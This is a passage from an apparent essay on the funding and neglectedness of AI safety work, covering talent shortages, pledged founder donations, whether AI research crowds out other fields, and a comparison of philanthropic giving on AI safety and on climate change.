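Still, a shortage of experienced people would explain why fellowships can reject nearly all their applicants while funders struggle to find anyone to lead a project. A field in that position isn't crowded, because useful work remains undone. It may be neglected when measured by working time but well supplied with money. Money can partly make up for the lack of working time, since higher salaries can attract people from other jobs, and Coefficient encourages its grantees to offer them.

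Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring. If 5% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $560 million a year, about as much as all the main charitable funders gave in 2025. Without more people to use the money well, the value of each extra dollar could fall faster than the logarithmic rule predicts.

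### Whether AI crowds out other work

More attention for AI could mean less for other research. The yearly number of computer science papers outside AI barely changed between 2013 and 2024. If it had grown by 3% a year, the low end of the growth rate for all journal papers, it would have reached about 512,000 instead of 373,000. That difference of 139,000 is close to the increase in yearly AI papers, which was 156,000.

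This looks like crowding out, but other areas of computer science might have grown slowly even without an AI boom. A better test would be to follow individual researchers and check whether they dropped their old questions or only added AI to their methods.

In other sciences too, AI's share of papers may be growing because researchers are adopting new methods rather than abandoning their subjects. The evidence of crowding out would be stronger if funders rejected good proposals for not involving AI.

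Within AI, conferences on planning and knowledge representation are shrinking, which suggests that neural networks are drawing people away from older methods. Many researchers think human-level reasoning needs explicit rules and logic. If they are right, the older methods may be neglected in the marginal sense, because a few more researchers could make a large difference. But neural networks may attract researchers because they work better, and a method that loses support for that reason isn't neglected.

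Charitable giving provides one small piece of evidence against crowding out. As Coefficient's spending on AI safety rose, its grants for biosecurity also grew, from $30 million in 2024 to over $150 million in 2026, and it expanded its work on global health and farm animals. Those causes might have received even more if Coefficient had spent less on AI safety.

### A comparison with climate change

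Coefficient estimates that charities and other donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, which seems high, since the total for 2025 was about $566 million after Coefficient had doubled its own giving. The gap in 2024 was probably wider than 20-fold, but it has since narrowed. If climate giving has stayed the same, it is now roughly 8 to 13 times the cautious estimate of $1.2 billion for AI safety in 2026.

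Under the logarithmic rule, a donor who considered AI safety and climate change equally serious and equally solvable would expect an extra dollar to achieve 8 to 13 times as much in AI safety. A donor who thought climate change was ten times as serious, or ten times as solvable, would expect an extra dollar to achieve about as much in either.

However, the comparison covers only philanthropy. Governments and companies also pay for emissions cuts and for much of the work on AI safety, so the ratio for all spending could be very different. The money also buys different things. Much of the cost of limiting climate change is building and installing technology that already works, such as wind turbines, while most AI safety money funds the search for methods that may not exist. A climate funder can estimate how many tonnes of emissions a project prevents. AI safety has no comparable unit, so its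 funders can't tell how much of the problem their money has solved.
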